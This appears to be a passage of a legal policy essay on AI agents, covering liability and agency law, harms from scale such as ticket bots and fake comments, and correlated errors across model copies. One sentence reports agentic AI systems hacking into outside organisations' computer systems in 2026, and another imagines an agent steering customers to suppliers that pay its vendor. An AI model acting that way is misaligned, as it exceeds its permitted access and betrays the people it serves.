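In tort, the law of civil wrongs, they fear that liability may fall on the wrong person or on nobody. The human nearest to the machine may take the blame despite having had little control, a problem Madeleine Elish has called the "moral crumple zone". They cite a Tesla driver who pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter after a fatal crash with Autopilot on. Alternatively, an organisation may profit from an AI agent and avoid paying for the harm it causes because no legal doctrine connects the organisation to that harm. Their example is a hiring agent that develops a discriminatory pattern nobody intended. It is not a very good example, because they also acknowledge that American discrimination law already holds employers liable for the effects of such tools, even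 when a vendor built them.

Mukherjee and Chang present their principle as an adaptation of the one in electronic-commerce law. But UNCITRAL identified what a signature was for and looked for another way to achieve it, whereas Mukherjee and Chang stop asking who contributed what, without identifying the purpose of a human contribution. In tort, their proposal leads to strict liability for developers in high-impact fields and wider liability for the organisations that deploy AI, with some relief for those that followed good procedures. This may be good policy, but it treats AI less favourably than people, because a developer could be liable for a decision that would have been nobody's fault if a human had made it.

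Their argument better supports the expert group's narrower rule. If the lift company is liable for the mistakes of both Tom and the agent, Samira does not need to know which of them made the mistake. If it is liable only for Tom's, it can argue that the agent made the mistake, and she will struggle to prove otherwise. Who made the mistake would still matter between the company and the agent's developer, but they can settle that in their contract.

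### What the law relies on in a human agent

Agency and employment law govern people and depend partly on human characteristics to work. To apply UNCITRAL's method, lawmakers would have to identify the legal function of each relevant characteristic and ask whether something else could serve that function for an AI agent.

Consent is probably the easiest to replace. It protects people from duties they did not choose and marks when the duties they accept begin. An AI agent has no such freedom to protect, and the deployer's decision to put it to work can mark when the duties begin. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that a language model does not meet the legal definition of agency because it cannot consent to it, but that the deployer has still configured the agent, given it credentials and presented it to the public as able to act.

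The duty of loyalty is harder to apply to an AI agent. A human agent must put the principal's interests first, and one who secretly takes a commission from a supplier generally has to hand it over to the principal. An AI purchasing agent takes no commissions, but it could steer customers towards suppliers that pay its vendor, and there would be no disloyal employee to pursue. Since the agent itself cannot owe a duty, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that the duty must move to someone else, such as the deployer. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, find that computer science's theory of agents has no equivalent of the legal duties on loyalty and conflicts of interest. They propose adding these duties to alignment, the training that makes a model's behaviour fit human goals and values.

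Pay and the fear of punishment motivate people to do what a contract cannot spell out. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) considers a user who tells an agent to turn 100,000 dollars into a million on a retail website within a few months. A human employee would understand that the instruction does not extend to fraud, and could lose their salary and perhaps their liberty by committing it. The user cannot offer the agent a bonus or threaten it with prison. The developer shaped the agent's behaviour in training, often with numerical rewards, but the user normally has no control over that training. Developers may be able to train agents to obey the law directly, which is a matter for the rules written specifically for AI agents.

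Kolt argues that the usual solutions when one person relies on another, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, might not work for AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. Desai and Riedl reply that software may be easier to monitor than people. They use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, then look for technical ways to do both, which is close to UNCITRAL's method. Much of their answer depends on application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program sends requests to another. The receiving program can refuse any request it is not set up to accept. They also suggest that an agent explain its plan before acting, so the user can correct it.

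The lift company could use an API to prevent the agent from closing a report about doors without an engineer's approval. This limit is firmer than any instruction to Tom, who could ignore it. But marking reports as routine is part of the agent's job, and an API that permits this will not prevent the agent from doing it at the wrong time. Software limits therefore work well as a substitute for rules about authority, but less well for judgement. They can also fail, as when agentic systems from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside organisations' computer systems in 2026, which Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) recall in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*. A dispatch agent with access to one database is much easier to contain, so Desai and Riedl's case is most convincing for narrow jobs.

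Liability can restore some deterrence by falling on the deployer, which can lose money even if the agent cannot. *How to Count AIs* (2026) warns that holding a human principal liable deters nothing, and may look unfair, if the principal had no practicable way to prevent the harm. This is a good objection to liability as a deterrent, but vicarious liability is also meant to compensate victims. Even when a company could not have prevented a particular mistake, liability affects how much work it gives to agents that make such mistakes.

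Finally, the law relies on there being someone to sue. Tom is personally liable to Samira, though he probably has little money and she would rather claim from his employer. An AI agent has no assets of its own. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan points out that corporations, Hindu idols and other non-human legal persons have always acted through human officeholders, who can be questioned, prosecuted and replaced. AI agents are the reverse, because they can act themselves but have no legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human is in charge of them. The expert group thought legal personality for AI unnecessary because harm can and should be attributable to existing people and organisations. That is plainly true of the lift company, which has a name and an address, but less clear when nobody can trace the agent. Some writers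 propose companies run by AI for that reason.

### Instrument or agent

Deborah DeMott, sole reporter for the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, concludes that AI agents are not agents in law. Her article *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*, reviewed in Mik's *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), describes agentic AI as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". Agency requires two persons, and technical complexity does not turn a tool into a person. DeMott warns against borrowing selected parts of agency law for AI, because legal terms may lose the meaning that the rest of the doctrine gives them.

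DeMott sees a use for apparent authority, the rule that a principal may be bound if it led others reasonably to believe that an agent could act for it. The rule protects customers who cannot know what instructions the agent received. Mik doubts that the rule is needed, since the user of a tool is responsible for it anyway. She also doubts that the rule fits, because the customer has to perceive both an agent and a principal, and someone dealing with a shopping bot on Amazon's website may think they are just dealing with Amazon.

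A Canadian tribunal took much the same view in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it answered that customers could apply for the discount after buying a ticket. The airline's policy did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. The tribunal awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

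Calling the chatbot an agent would not have helped Air Canada, because a principal is often liable for what its agent tells customers. To avoid liability, the airline needed the chatbot to be something more independent than an agent. The tribunal's decision does not bind other courts, but it illustrates that a court may have little need for agency law when a business presents a system to the public as its own.

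An intermediate position is to sort cases by how the human and the system interacted. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) distinguishes pure tool use, collaborative planning and autonomous drift, and leaves pure tool use to the ordinary law on defective products and warnings. This would avoid forcing every case into one category, but it could be hard to tell where collaboration ends and drift begins, as in the mixed work of Tom and his sorting system.

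### How the law stands in December 2026

The expert group's human-helper rule has not become EU law. The Commission later proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have eased the victim's burden of proof in fault-based claims, but announced its withdrawal in February 2025. Courts therefore mostly have to apply existing law.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers led by the senior judge Geoffrey Vos, published its final Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms under the law of England and Wales in July 2026. The statement is not binding, but it is likely to influence courts because they have decided few such cases. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the Taskforce maintained its earlier conclusion that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI tool. A party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person that is itself liable, and an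 AI tool is not a legal person. If an employee misuses an AI agent, however, the employer can still be vicariously liable for the employee.

This is the opposite of the expert group's proposal, but the practical difference is smaller than it looks. The Taskforce considered it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. Misjudging a fault report is an obvious risk of using an AI dispatcher, so the lift company's liability would depend largely on what the agent could do and how closely the company supervised it, or should have. The difference from Tom's case would matter most if the company had tested the agent thoroughly and checked its decisions regularly, because it might then owe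 Samira nothing, whereas the same care over Tom would be no defence.

Some duties also leave a party liable even if it delegates the work. Hospitals owe such a duty to their patients, and employers owe their employees a safe system of work. Mishcon de Reya reports that the Taskforce expects the party that owes the duty to be liable for harm an AI system causes, even if that party was not negligent in allowing the system's use. So the hospital with the surgical robot would probably be liable under English law, as the expert group wanted, though for a different reason. The lift company's own engineers could rely on the employer's duty. Samira probably could not, because she was a visitor to someone else's building.

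The Taskforce also considered cases where several parties each breached a duty and contributed to one injury, but no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. A court may then accept proof that a party "materially contributed to the damage". This could help where Tom, the company and the developer all played a part, and it weakens the claim that only a new principle can deal with inseparable contributions. But the Law Gazette reports that the Taskforce still saw a risk of "liability gaps" over proving causation when autonomous systems make decisions.

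English law can reduce a victim's compensation if the victim was partly at fault, and the Taskforce saw no reason to exclude AI cases. If Samira had put her hand between the closing doors, her share of the blame might depend partly on who received the blame people would otherwise assign to the AI. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 199 American participants acting as jurors in two scenarios each, such as a voice-cloning scam. Participants first divided fault between the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. They then learned that the AI was not a legal person and divided the fault again without it. In the first round, 36% assigned some fault to the AI. Some of this blame moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of those cases, depending on the calculation.

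If jurors blame a human employee, vicarious liability usually makes the employer liable. No equivalent rule settles who is liable when they blame an AI system, so the finding supports the expert group's concern about victims. It does not prove that victims would have done better against a human employee, because the experiment did not include a version in which a person made the same mistake. Nguyen and colleagues propose letting a victim recover the full compensation due from any party that deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care. That would protect the victim if another defendant could not pay, but it would not replace the compensation lost when jurors shifted part of the fault to the victim.

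Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. The statute does not create a claim, so Samira would still need to prove negligence or find another basis for liability. Employers have no comparable defence when a human employee causes harm, since the employee's independent judgement does not by itself end the employer's liability.

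The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence, and does not depend on comparing an AI agent to an employee. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. As Mukherjee and Chang note, it expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product and treats AI providers as manufacturers. Samira could therefore claim from the developer of the dispatch agent for her broken wrist. In England she probably could not, because the Taskforce thinks strict product liability is likely to matter only where AI is part of a physical product, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*.

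Even in the EU, she would have to show that the agent was defective, meaning it did not provide the safety people are entitled to expect. One bad decision does not necessarily prove that. Courts can presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But the directive covers death, injury and damage to private property or data, not purely financial loss, so it would not have helped Moffatt.

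### Where the label matters

Samira can sue the company for its own negligence, or the developer for a defective product, without anyone calling the AI an agent. A business can also be responsible for statements on its own website without being the AI's principal. Contract law doesn't need the label either, because its attribution rules treat the system as a tool and bind the business that uses it. The label does matter for vicarious liability in English law, although a legislature could create an equivalent rule by statute without making AI a legal person, as the expert group suggested.

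Such a statute would have to define which acts count. An employer is not normally liable for what an employee does outside the course of employment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* discusses *Shyama Devi*, a 1978 Indian Supreme Court case in which an employee's fraud fell outside it. The paper suggests that the corresponding question for an AI agent would be whether the act was within its configured scope. That test works if the lift company's agent starts ordering spare parts without permission. But if the scope covers only what the deployer intended, the deployer could escape liability for the unexpected actions that worry victims most. A better test would be whether the action was a foreseeable result of the job the agent was given.

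Agency law also treats principals as knowing some of what their agents know. If the caretaker tells Tom about the doors, a court may treat the company as knowing about them. DeMott thinks applying this rule to AI could simplify litigation, but it could also make a company responsible for knowing everything its agent had processed or could have inferred. Mik objects that the rule was made for knowledge in human brains, and that it is difficult to extract what a neural network "knows" from its weights. The caretaker's reports are an easier case because they are stored as ordinary text. A court could find that the company should have read them, or at least had someone check the agent's work, without deciding whether the agent knew anything. The rule would matter more if the only warning were a pattern that no human had noticed across thousands of reports the agent had processed.

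A court can sometimes treat the company behind an AI as the legal agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants claim that Workday's AI screening tools discriminate on grounds such as race and age. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes the dispute as a test of whether a developer can avoid liability by presenting itself as a passive toolmaker. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, filed a brief arguing that an AI vendor can be liable as an employer's agent. In 2024 the court allowed the claim to proceed on that basis, because employers had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting candidates to Workday. It found nothing in the discrimination statutes that distinguished delegating this work to software from delegating it to a person. Workday can consent to a contract, owe duties and pay damages, so the court could apply agency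 law without deciding the legal status of its software.

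## Scale: rules that depended on human effort

The rules on contracts and liability apply to one order or one decision at a time. AI agents can also undermine a rule by repeating a permitted action far more often than people would.

Suppose a town fines drivers 40 euros for bad parking and lets anyone appeal for free. Ivo thinks his fine was a mistake, but to appeal he would have to photograph the sign, read the by-law and write a letter, which would take about two hours. If he values his time at 15 euros an hour, those two hours are worth 30 euros to him, so an appeal is worth making only if his chance of winning is above 75%. With an AI agent he might spend five minutes, worth 1.25 euros, and an appeal would be worth making if his chance of winning were above about 3%.

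In general, using a right is worthwhile when *pV* > *f* + *wt*, where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the value of success, *f* is the official fee, *t* is the time needed and *w* is the value of an hour. Lawmakers usually set only the fee. The time is a practical limit, meaning one that comes from the time, cost or effort of human action rather than from the rule's wording. An AI agent can remove most of this limit without any change to the by-law.

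The town never wrote this limit down, but it relied on it when it hired two clerks to hear appeals. The limit discouraged most drivers with hopeless cases. But it also put off people with good cases who were busy or found official letters hard to write, and it hardly affected a retired solicitor with a weak case and plenty of time.

Lawmakers who rely on functional equivalence can easily miss a limit that came from human effort. UNCITRAL listed eleven reasons why a law might require writing, and the effort of writing was not one of them. The omission did no harm in trade law, because merchants want orders to be easy to place. But a lawmaker who compares one appeal from Ivo with one from his agent will find the same grounds and evidence, and will notice a difference only after counting how many appeals each files.

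### More of the same harm, or a new kind

McKenna and Hartzog (2026), in *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, distinguish two ways the amount of an activity can matter. Sometimes "scale is more", meaning that the harm grows with the number of acts but stays the same in kind. In other cases "scale is different", because many acts together produce an effect that a few would not have produced at all. Vaccination is one of their examples. Each dose protects one person, but herd immunity, which stops a disease from spreading, appears only once enough people are vaccinated.

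They describe four such changes. At scale, an activity may begin to affect people who took no part in it, create a problem that did not exist at a small scale, undermine the assumptions that made a single act look harmless, or change which remedies work. In one example, a program that copies public web pages can seem "functionally equivalent" to a person who reads them and takes notes. But hardly anyone would have gathered so much information by hand, so the people it described had been hard to find in practice.

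The distinction affects the choice of remedy. If scale only produces more harms of the same kind, lawmakers can multiply a penalty by the number of violations or let victims combine their claims in a class action. Neither remedy necessarily helps people outside the case who are harmed by the violations' combined effect.

The line is not always sharp. McKenna and Hartzog treat copyright takedown notices as a case of "more". Rights holders send online platforms so many notices that the platforms have a strong incentive to build automated systems, such as YouTube's Content ID, which also block some lawful uses. The volume of notices therefore harms people whose lawful videos are blocked. By McKenna and Hartzog's own criteria, that looks like a change in who is affected. The same could happen in the town. If appeals rise from 400 a year to 8,000 and the clerks start to skim them, drivers who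 wrote their own letters will also get a worse hearing.

### Ticket bots

Fans used to sleep on the sidewalk to get good seats at American concerts, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law. Online sales ended that, but then resellers began using computer programs to buy the best seats. Congress responded with the *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016*, or BOTS Act, which makes it unlawful for "any person" to circumvent a technological control that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits.

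The FTC explains that, despite its name, the Act also covers buyers who get round a limit with fake identities instead of bots. In a 2026 case, the agency alleged that the broker Elite Events employed hundreds of people, many of them abroad, to buy tickets through fictitious accounts. MyChesCo's *FTC Targets Ticket Broker Over Bulk Buying Tactics* reports that 75 accounts allegedly bought 277 tickets to one Metallica concert with a limit of six. That is an average of fewer than four tickets per account, and nobody would have objected if 75 separate fans had made the same purchases.

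Other cases involve many more tickets. In August 2025 the FTC accused Key Investment Group of using thousands of fictitious accounts and other methods to buy at least 379,776 tickets in 14 months, or about 900 a day, for nearly 57 million dollars, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported. In October 2026 the US government sued another broker, REPS and Company, for allegedly buying more than 18 million tickets and making 120 million dollars by reselling them, according to WSOC-TV's *US government tries to crack down on alleged resale ticket schemes* (2026). If the 120 million is profit, it comes to less than 7 dollars a ticket, which is too little for most people to sleep on a sidewalk to buy one.

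Penalties have not kept up with these volumes. In the first case under the Act, three New York brokers agreed to a judgment of more than 31 million dollars, but the FTC required them to pay only 3.7 million because they could not afford more. Paul Ohm, a legal scholar whom McKenna and Hartzog discuss, argues that penalties proportional to the number of victims are too light on giant platforms, whose power grows faster than their size. With ticket brokers, by contrast, the penalties can be too large to collect, because cheap automation lets a fairly small firm break the law so many times that it cannot pay for every violation.

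When there are too many wrongdoers to pursue, regulators may instead pursue the companies that enable them. The FTC has sued Ticketmaster for allegedly enabling scalpers and profiting from them, and in September 2026 a court let the case go ahead (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*). Ticketmaster's parent company, Live Nation, argued that the suit distorts the Bots Act and punishes Ticketmaster for abuse by others (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*). S. 196, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would explicitly require ticket sellers to have controls that enforce their ticket limits. Sellers would bear the cost of checking and would probably pass some of it on to fans.

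### Mass comments

US agencies generally invite public comments before they change a rule. They can receive any number of comments, but their staff have limited time to read them. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments before it repealed net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

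About 8.5 million of the fake comments came from a campaign funded by the broadband industry, and another 7.7 million came from one 19-year-old college student, according to Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*. The industry's contractors received more than $4 million, or roughly 50 cents a comment. Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) adds that the investigation found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew of the fraud.

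One fake comment does almost no harm, but 18 million of them made the totals useless as a sign of what the public thought, and so devalued the 4 million or so genuine comments as well. That is a new kind of harm in McKenna and Hartzog's sense. It would matter less if agencies considered only the arguments in comments, since a good argument is just as good among millions of bad ones, though someone would still have to find it.

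### Scale before AI agents

One objection is that AI agents need no new rules because companies and bulk mailers have always acted at scale. Both cases support this objection. Elite Events allegedly used human buyers, and the comment fraud took place years before today's language models. An agent-specific rule would have missed the human buyers, whereas a rule for "any person" covers them and any software that replaces them.

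The objection is right about the wording of such rules, but it leaves out how much money it used to take to operate at scale. A broker that employs hundreds of buyers is easier to find and must earn enough to pay them. Nobody would hire an office abroad to contest Ivo's 40-euro fine. The net-neutrality case is a better guide to what happens when these costs fall, because one student produced almost as many fake comments as a campaign that cost over 4 million dollars.

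The brokers and the fake commenters also deceived someone. Suppose instead that 8,000 drivers each ask an AI agent to appeal against one real fine. None of them lies or exceeds a limit, and there is no broker to sue. Regulating only the largest operators would not help either. McKenna and Hartzog describe a proposed US law that takes this approach, with criteria that include having more than 50 million monthly users in the country. The law has plenty of experience with one company that performs a million acts, but it is harder to regulate a million people who each do one thing they would previously have found too much trouble, because none of them has done anything unusual.

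### A conference that received twice as many papers

Researchers in theoretical computer science are already dealing with a flood of mostly legitimate submissions. The Symposium on Theory of Computing, one of their leading conferences, received about 800 papers in each of 2025 and 2026. Its organisers say AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems, even for authors who do not understand them. They expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, or perhaps many more if they did nothing.

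They therefore changed the rules before the deadline. Under the STOC call for papers, authors may use AI but must disclose any substantial use. All listed authors must be human, and no one may appear on more than five submissions. Each paper also needs a 20-to-30-minute video of an author explaining it. After the deadline on 2 November 2026, the public list of STOC submissions contained 1,665 papers. That is about 17 for each of the 99 programme committee members if only one person reads each paper, and several usually do.

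Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the cap, but it did not prevent a doubling. One likely reason is that few authors reach such a cap, so it doesn't stop thousands of people from each sending one more paper than they used to. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which covers machine learning, has a limit of 20 papers per author for 2027, and fewer than 0.2% of its authors had exceeded that number the year before. Its submissions still tripled to 60,000, by STOC's count. The video requirement may still reduce STOC's count of 1,665, which predates the video deadline, because STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn.

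Many of the extra papers may be good. Feige (2026) says in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that works done almost entirely by AI, and comparable in quality to papers at major conferences, are becoming more frequent. Conferences still want good papers written with AI, whereas ticket bots do nothing for fans. Reviewers' attention has become scarce, and so have speakers who can answer questions about their own results.

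In 2026, about 20% of submissions to ICLR had no author qualified to review for the conference. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without a full review, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. But they found excellent papers in this group, so for 2027 they limited such authors to one paper each instead of excluding them.

### Rights that were too much trouble to use

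More appeals might also be good for the town. If 8,000 drivers appeal and half of them win, the wardens were making thousands of mistakes, and most of the wrongly fined drivers had been paying because an appeal wasn't worth two hours. The town would have to hire more clerks, but it had been saving that money at the drivers' expense.

Privacy law has many rights of this sort. People can tell a company to stop selling their data, but thousands of companies hold data about them. McKenna and Hartzog cite the privacy scholar Daniel Solove, who asks whether people are supposed to opt out thousands of times. They conclude that giving individuals control over their data fails at scale. An AI agent could send the thousands of requests, removing part of the reason for this failure. But this would not answer their other objection, that many self-interested choices may not add up to what is good for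 society.

Some practical limits exist because a company wants them. McKenna and Hartzog mention the extra steps that websites insert when a customer tries to cancel an account. If an AI agent can get through them in ten seconds, it is hard to see why the law should protect those steps. Before lawmakers replace a practical limit that nobody enacted, they should ask what it was for, as UNCITRAL does with enacted requirements. An appeal that takes two hours discourages hopeless cases, which may be worth preserving by other means, but a legislature could not openly defend discouraging good cases.

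### What could replace the effort

Per-person caps work best for scarce things that each person needs only a little of, such as concert seats. They burden people who have good reasons to exceed them. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), worries that STOC's cap may hurt students with an active adviser, presumably because the adviser's five places will run out. ICLR's organisers doubt anyone can contribute meaningfully to 20 papers, but they set the cap there partly because junior researchers cannot always control which papers the head of their group joins. They also acknowledge that their limits tempt senior researchers to sell or give their names to papers they did not work on. Enforcing any cap requires knowing who is behind each account or agent. A cap would not reduce the parking appeals, since each driver files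 only one.

A fee replaces time with money. If the town charged 20 euros and refunded it to winners, Ivo would risk 21.25 euros, including the value of his five minutes, to save 40. His appeal would be worth making at any chance above about 35%, instead of 3% without the fee. A driver with a very strong case would lose almost nothing, which makes the fee a better filter than the two-hour letter. But the driver must have 20 euros to spare, and people with little money often have more time than cash.

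A fee looks much worse for public comments. A one-dollar charge would have stopped the student, who would have owed 7.7 million dollars, but it would have raised the cost of the industry's 8.5 million fakes from about 4 million dollars to about 12.5 million, which a large industry might well have paid. It would also have charged every genuine commenter for writing to their own government. McKenna and Hartzog suggest making a technology more expensive to use as the scale of use increases. An agency could apply this by making each commenter's first few comments free, which would spare ordinary people, but it would again have to know who was commenting.

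STOC's videos serve as proof of effort. At 20 to 30 minutes each, 1,665 videos add up to between 555 and 830 hours of recording, not counting preparation, and reviewers don't have to watch them. Computational Complexity supports the added friction but raises the concern that the videos will count against non-native English speakers. This concern is reasonable because STOC allows reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

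The video still has a better justification than effort for its own sake. Writing a paper used to be good evidence that the author understood it, and once AI could write papers, the organisers looked for other evidence of understanding. This is close to functional equivalence, except that the old process had provided the evidence by accident. Making Ivo write his appeal by hand, by contrast, would prove only that he had spent the time. Fortnow trusts the video because faking one with AI is too expensive "at least for now", so it may not work for long.

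The recipient can also automate. STOC lets reviewers use language models to check proofs and earlier work, although they must still judge the paper themselves. The town could group all the appeals about the same badly placed sign and decide them together, which would probably be quicker and more consistent than making 300 separate decisions. Most of the burden would still fall on the institution, but some would fall on people with unusual cases, as it does when copyright filters block lawful videos. An error in the sorting program would also affect every case it handled. For the parking appeals, it seems best to start by grouping them and having a person check the odd cases, and to add a refundable fee only if the clerks still cannot cope. For concert tickets, faster processing would not create more seats, so sellers would still need a limit per buyer or a lottery with one entry per person.

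## Copying: one system acting as many

An email can exist in a hundred copies without harming anyone, so UNCITRAL's tests for writing and signatures did not have to deal with copying. With some trade documents, copying can cause harm. When a carrier takes 300 sacks of coffee from Santos to Hamburg, it issues a bill of lading, and whoever presents that paper in Hamburg can collect the coffee. The exporter can sell the coffee while it is still at sea by handing the paper to a buyer. If the bill were an ordinary computer file, the exporter could send identical copies to two buyers and take money from both.

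### A file that only one person can hold

UNCITRAL's 2005 Convention excluded bills of lading because protection against unauthorised copies needed a combination of legal, technological and business solutions that nobody had fully developed. UNCITRAL returned to the subject in its 2017 Model Law on Electronic Transferable Records. According to the Explanatory Note, the uniqueness of a paper document serves to prevent several people from claiming performance of the same obligation. The drafters first tried to require electronic records to be unique too, but gave this up because it may be technically impossible to guarantee that nobody can replicate a file, though paper offers no absolute guarantee either.

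The drafters replaced uniqueness with two conditions. Under article 10, a reliable method must identify one electronic record as *the* transferable record, which the Note calls "singularity". Copies may exist, but they carry no right to the coffee. The drafters left out adjectives such as "authoritative" because they feared these would bring back the idea of uniqueness and cause litigation. Under article 11, a reliable method must establish that a person has exclusive control of the record, and identify that person. Control replaces possession of the paper, and transferring control replaces handing it over.

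A registry could meet both conditions. It would hold the record for the coffee and show the exporter as the person in control. When the exporter sells, the registry enters the buyer instead, and the exporter can no longer claim the coffee or sell it again. The system has to meet each condition separately, because one person could have exclusive control of several records for the same coffee, or two people could both control the only record. As with other electronic originals, the system must also preserve the record's integrity, though it may allow authorised changes. If traders replace a paper bill with an electronic one, the paper bill loses its effect.

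So functional equivalence could cope with copying once the drafters noticed that the law had relied on a physical property of paper. Similarly, licensing rules don't mention that a doctor can treat only so many patients, or that one doctor's mistakes are largely separate from another's, because both were always true. For AI agents, however, singularity would be the wrong condition. Ten thousand instances can do ten thousand different jobs without conflict, which is much of their value, but the danger is that they all make the same mistake.

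### The same average, a different risk

Suppose 10,000 doctors each decide on one request to renew a prescription, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a dangerous drug interaction. On average, 10 patients will receive a dangerous prescription. If 10,000 instances of an AI agent with the same error rate replace the doctors, the average is still 10, so a lawmaker who compares averages will find the two equivalent.

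The difference lies in the correlation between errors, *r*, which is 0 if one instance's error tells us nothing about the others and 1 if they all err together. Count each error as 1 and each correct decision as 0. With an error rate of *p*, a single decision has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs of instances then adds a covariance of *rp*(1 − *p*). The total number of errors therefore has:

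mean = *Np*

variance = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far the total typically strays from the mean. For *N* = 10,000 and *p* = 0.001:

| Correlation *r* | Expected errors | Standard deviation | Chance that a second instance errs if the first has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | about 3 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 10 | about 100 | about 10% |
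| 1 | 10 | about 316 | 100% |

Suppose the instances handle 10,000 requests every day. With no correlation, there will usually be between 4 and 16 errors a day. With full correlation, there will be none on 999 days out of 1,000, and on the remaining day all 10,000 patients will receive a dangerous prescription. A correlation of 0.1 could arise if each instance follows a shared judgement about 32% of the time and otherwise decides independently. There would be about 7 errors on most days, and about 3,170 on one day in 1,000. A regulator who watched this system for three months would have a 91% chance of seeing no bad day, and would probably conclude that it was safer than the doctors.

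Insurers want many customers because independent losses average out, but adding instances does not make the outcome more predictable when their losses are correlated. At a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation stays at about ten times the mean, however many instances there are. With 10,000 instances, a correlation of only 0.0001 doubles the variance that independent losses would have.

These correlations are illustrative, and the real value depends on the type of error. If one instance misreads a blurred label, that gives no reason to expect errors elsewhere, but a model that has learned something false about a drug may repeat it for every patient who takes that drug. Doctors' errors are correlated too, because doctors read the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines. But they also differ in training and experience, and some will notice that a guideline is wrong.

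Rules about individual error do not measure *r*. A licensing exam tests whether one doctor's error rate is low enough, and negligence law covers whether one decision met the standard of care. Neither had to account for correlation while each doctor treated a limited number of patients. Second opinions implicitly rely on low correlation. If two doctors each miss one drug interaction in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same one about once in a million cases. Two instances of a model with the same error rate and a correlation of 0.1 will both miss it about once in 10,000. A deployer that uses one copy of a model to check another therefore gets much less protection than the error rates suggest.

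### Driverless cars

In December 2023 two Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, and Waymo's software wrongly predicted how it would move. Two human drivers might have made the same mistake, but the first crash would have been little reason to expect the second. Waymo updated the software across its fleet and reported this as a recall.

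Traffic enforcement assumes a driver whom the police can stop and fine. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that driverless cars in California had broken traffic rules without penalty until the state wrote new rules based on a statute, Assembly Bill 1777. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles announced the regulations in April 2026, and since 1 July police officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see an alleged violation.

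The notice is addressed to the manufacturer. According to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer may tell the car's remote operator about the notice and leave it in the car with the registration papers. The manufacturer must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marked the case for priority review because the car's driving seemed dangerous. A manufacturer that fails to do so may lose its permit. The DMV then investigates and decides what the manufacturer must fix, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. If the manufacturer cannot fix it, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit.

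This is a better substitute for a ticket than a fine sent to the company. A ticket is meant to change how one person drives, and the equivalent for a fleet is to change the software. But the officer sees only one car. If it made an illegal turn because the software misread a new sign, other cars may be making the same turn. Only the manufacturer has the records to find out, so it would make sense to require it to search the whole fleet's records with each notice.

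Penalty points would not work well for a fleet either. Suppose a human driver commits 4 violations in a year while driving 15,000 kilometres, and a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis commits 400 while driving 60 million. The fleet has 100 times as many violations, but the human commits them 40 times as often per kilometre. A limit designed for one person would take the safer driver off the road within days. It would be more sensible to judge a fleet by its rate of violations, their severity, and whether they continued after the manufacturer had time to fix the cause. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports that repeated or severe violations may lead to "incremental enforcement actions", which gives the DMV some room to do this.

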